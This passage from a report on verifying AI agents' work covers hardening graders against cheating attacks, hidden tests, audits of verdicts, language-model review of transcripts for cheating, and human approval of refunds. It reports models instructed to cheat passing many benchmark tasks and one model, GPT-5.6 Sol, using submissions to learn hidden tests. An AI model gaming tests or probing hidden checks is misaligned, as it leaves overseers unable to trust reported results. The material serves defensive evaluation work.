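Later rounds of repair helped less than early ones. Attacks made with access to the code succeeded 96.1% of the time at the start of the loop, 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Repeated repairs still worked better than a single large one, as they did in the BenchJack audit. When the fixer got up to 15 attacks at once and made one repair, with the same approvals, attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time.

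The approvals make the grader slightly easier to attack. Without them, attacks with the code succeeded 57.5% of the time, but honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at the attacks would have chosen the grader without approvals, which is worse overall.

Results were weaker on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. After the repairs, 35.1% of the attacks Claude Opus 5 made without hints still passed, and the pass rate for honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The method is cheap, at an estimated $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for KernelBench, excluding some of the calls to reviewing models.

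Both teams also audited existing benchmarks by telling leading models to cheat without showing them the grader. The June paper reports that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) could be passed this way, and the October paper reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). The papers give the same number of successful attacks and appear to describe the same audit, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Held-out tests and audits

Held-out tests, like those in SWE-bench, stay hidden from the agent. Ray gave a grader 16 wrong programs and four correct ones. When the grader used only the visible tests and accepted printed answers, it passed all 16 wrong programs. When it used hidden tests and required exact return values, it rejected all 16 and still passed the four correct ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones, to catch programs that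 only store the expected answers.

Someone has to write these hidden tests, and the tests can reject good work if they require something the instructions don't mention, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that gets results from the tests often enough can also learn what they check. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests, and a model in training gets thousands of results. A developer should therefore keep some tests for measurement and never use them for rewards.

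Without such a reserve, the training record can look fine while the work gets worse. In small simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the share of accepted answers could keep rising while the share of correct ones eventually fell. Independent audits could distinguish correct answers from accepted errors, which was impossible using only the information available during training. The more of the cheating the audits covered at the start, the less of it remained at the end.

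When tests for a check are too hard to write, developers can also audit its actual verdicts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used thousands of small graders, each written by a model for one mathematical statement. The researchers gave up on a hand-written test suite because the graders used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but worked on the answers that came up. They checked 177 verdicts instead. Two of the 101 accepted answers were wrong, and two of the 76 rejected answers were right.

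An audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. With two errors in 101, the true share of wrong answers among the accepted ones could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. The audit also covers only the model's current answers, so the developer has to repeat it as the model changes.

### Reading transcripts

CAISI has too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses language models to search them for cheating. It gives the models a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. The models can also use an "other" category and flag any solution that differs from the intended one.

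CAISI recommends several ways to make the reviewers more reliable:

- Start with reviewers that flag too much, have people check the flags, and then narrow the rules.
- Use several models. Where they disagree, the rule is often unclear.
- Tell the reviewers whether the agent passed and what the intended solution was. Without this, they flagged many legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles.
- Have them cite message numbers, so that a person can find the passage quickly.
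- Keep the human labels and test later versions of the reviewers on them.

The reviewers still miss cases, as Claude models did in ImpossibleBench. Review also comes too late to prevent anything, so it suits graders better than gates. It does find other problems. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a model look weaker than it is.

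CAISI also advises evaluators to close the gaps that reviews reveal. It now runs its coding tests offline and, in its hacking tests, limits internet access to package installation and approved websites. It recommends that evaluators protect scoring files, remove old project histories that contain the solution, and publish the settings they used. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without access.

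Clear rules also help. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid looking up any further details of a flaw. The new ones let the agent download the program's source code, as a human researcher would, but forbid looking up analyses or finished attacks. They also state that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms in the review. Evaluators can discard runs that break the rules by hand if there are few of them, but if there are many, CAISI suggests adding a model to the scoring that fails them automatically.

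### Adding a model to the code

In the earlier example of retries, a grader that was right 95% of the time left only 68% of the accepted work correct. Suppose the developer adds a model that passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, and requires both to agree. If their errors are independent, together they pass

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of correct attempts and 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of wrong ones,

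and the share of accepted work that is correct rises to 90%. The price is that about one correct attempt in seven now fails, against one in twenty before. The gain is smaller if a wrong attempt that slips past the code also tends to look right to the model.

Code and a model can also work together to check an action before it runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks selected actions of agents on τ²-bench. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts in the tool records. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change, and gives each answer a probability. Before the agent changes the records, an answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

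The share of telecom tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For airline tasks, the share rose for four agents and fell for two. The researchers compared the whole system with an unchecked agent, so the gains may come from the code, the model or the extra chance to revise.

Some of the model's questions caused too many false rejects. One check, meant to stop agents from giving up too early, flagged 26% of the hand-offs to a human in airline conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. The researchers switched it off for the airline. JevAct also can't guarantee that a rule holds, because after it refuses a change twice, the agent's next proposal goes through unchecked. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but a limit on refunds needs a gate that keeps refusing.

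### Asking a person

A manager can judge the refunds that code can't evaluate, but the main drawback is the time this takes. At two minutes per refund, reviewing 1,000 refunds takes about 33 hours, while reviewing 50 of them takes less than two.

A manager who approves a refund based on the agent's summary is checking only the agent's account of it. The approval screen should show the order and amount from the call that the harness will run, along with the customer's history from the database. People may also stop looking closely when almost every request is fine.

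The shop can measure this the same way it tests the gate, by putting a few test-order refunds that should be refused into the manager's queue and counting how many the manager approves. If that number is high, the shop can send fewer, better-chosen cases or ask a second manager to approve the largest refunds.
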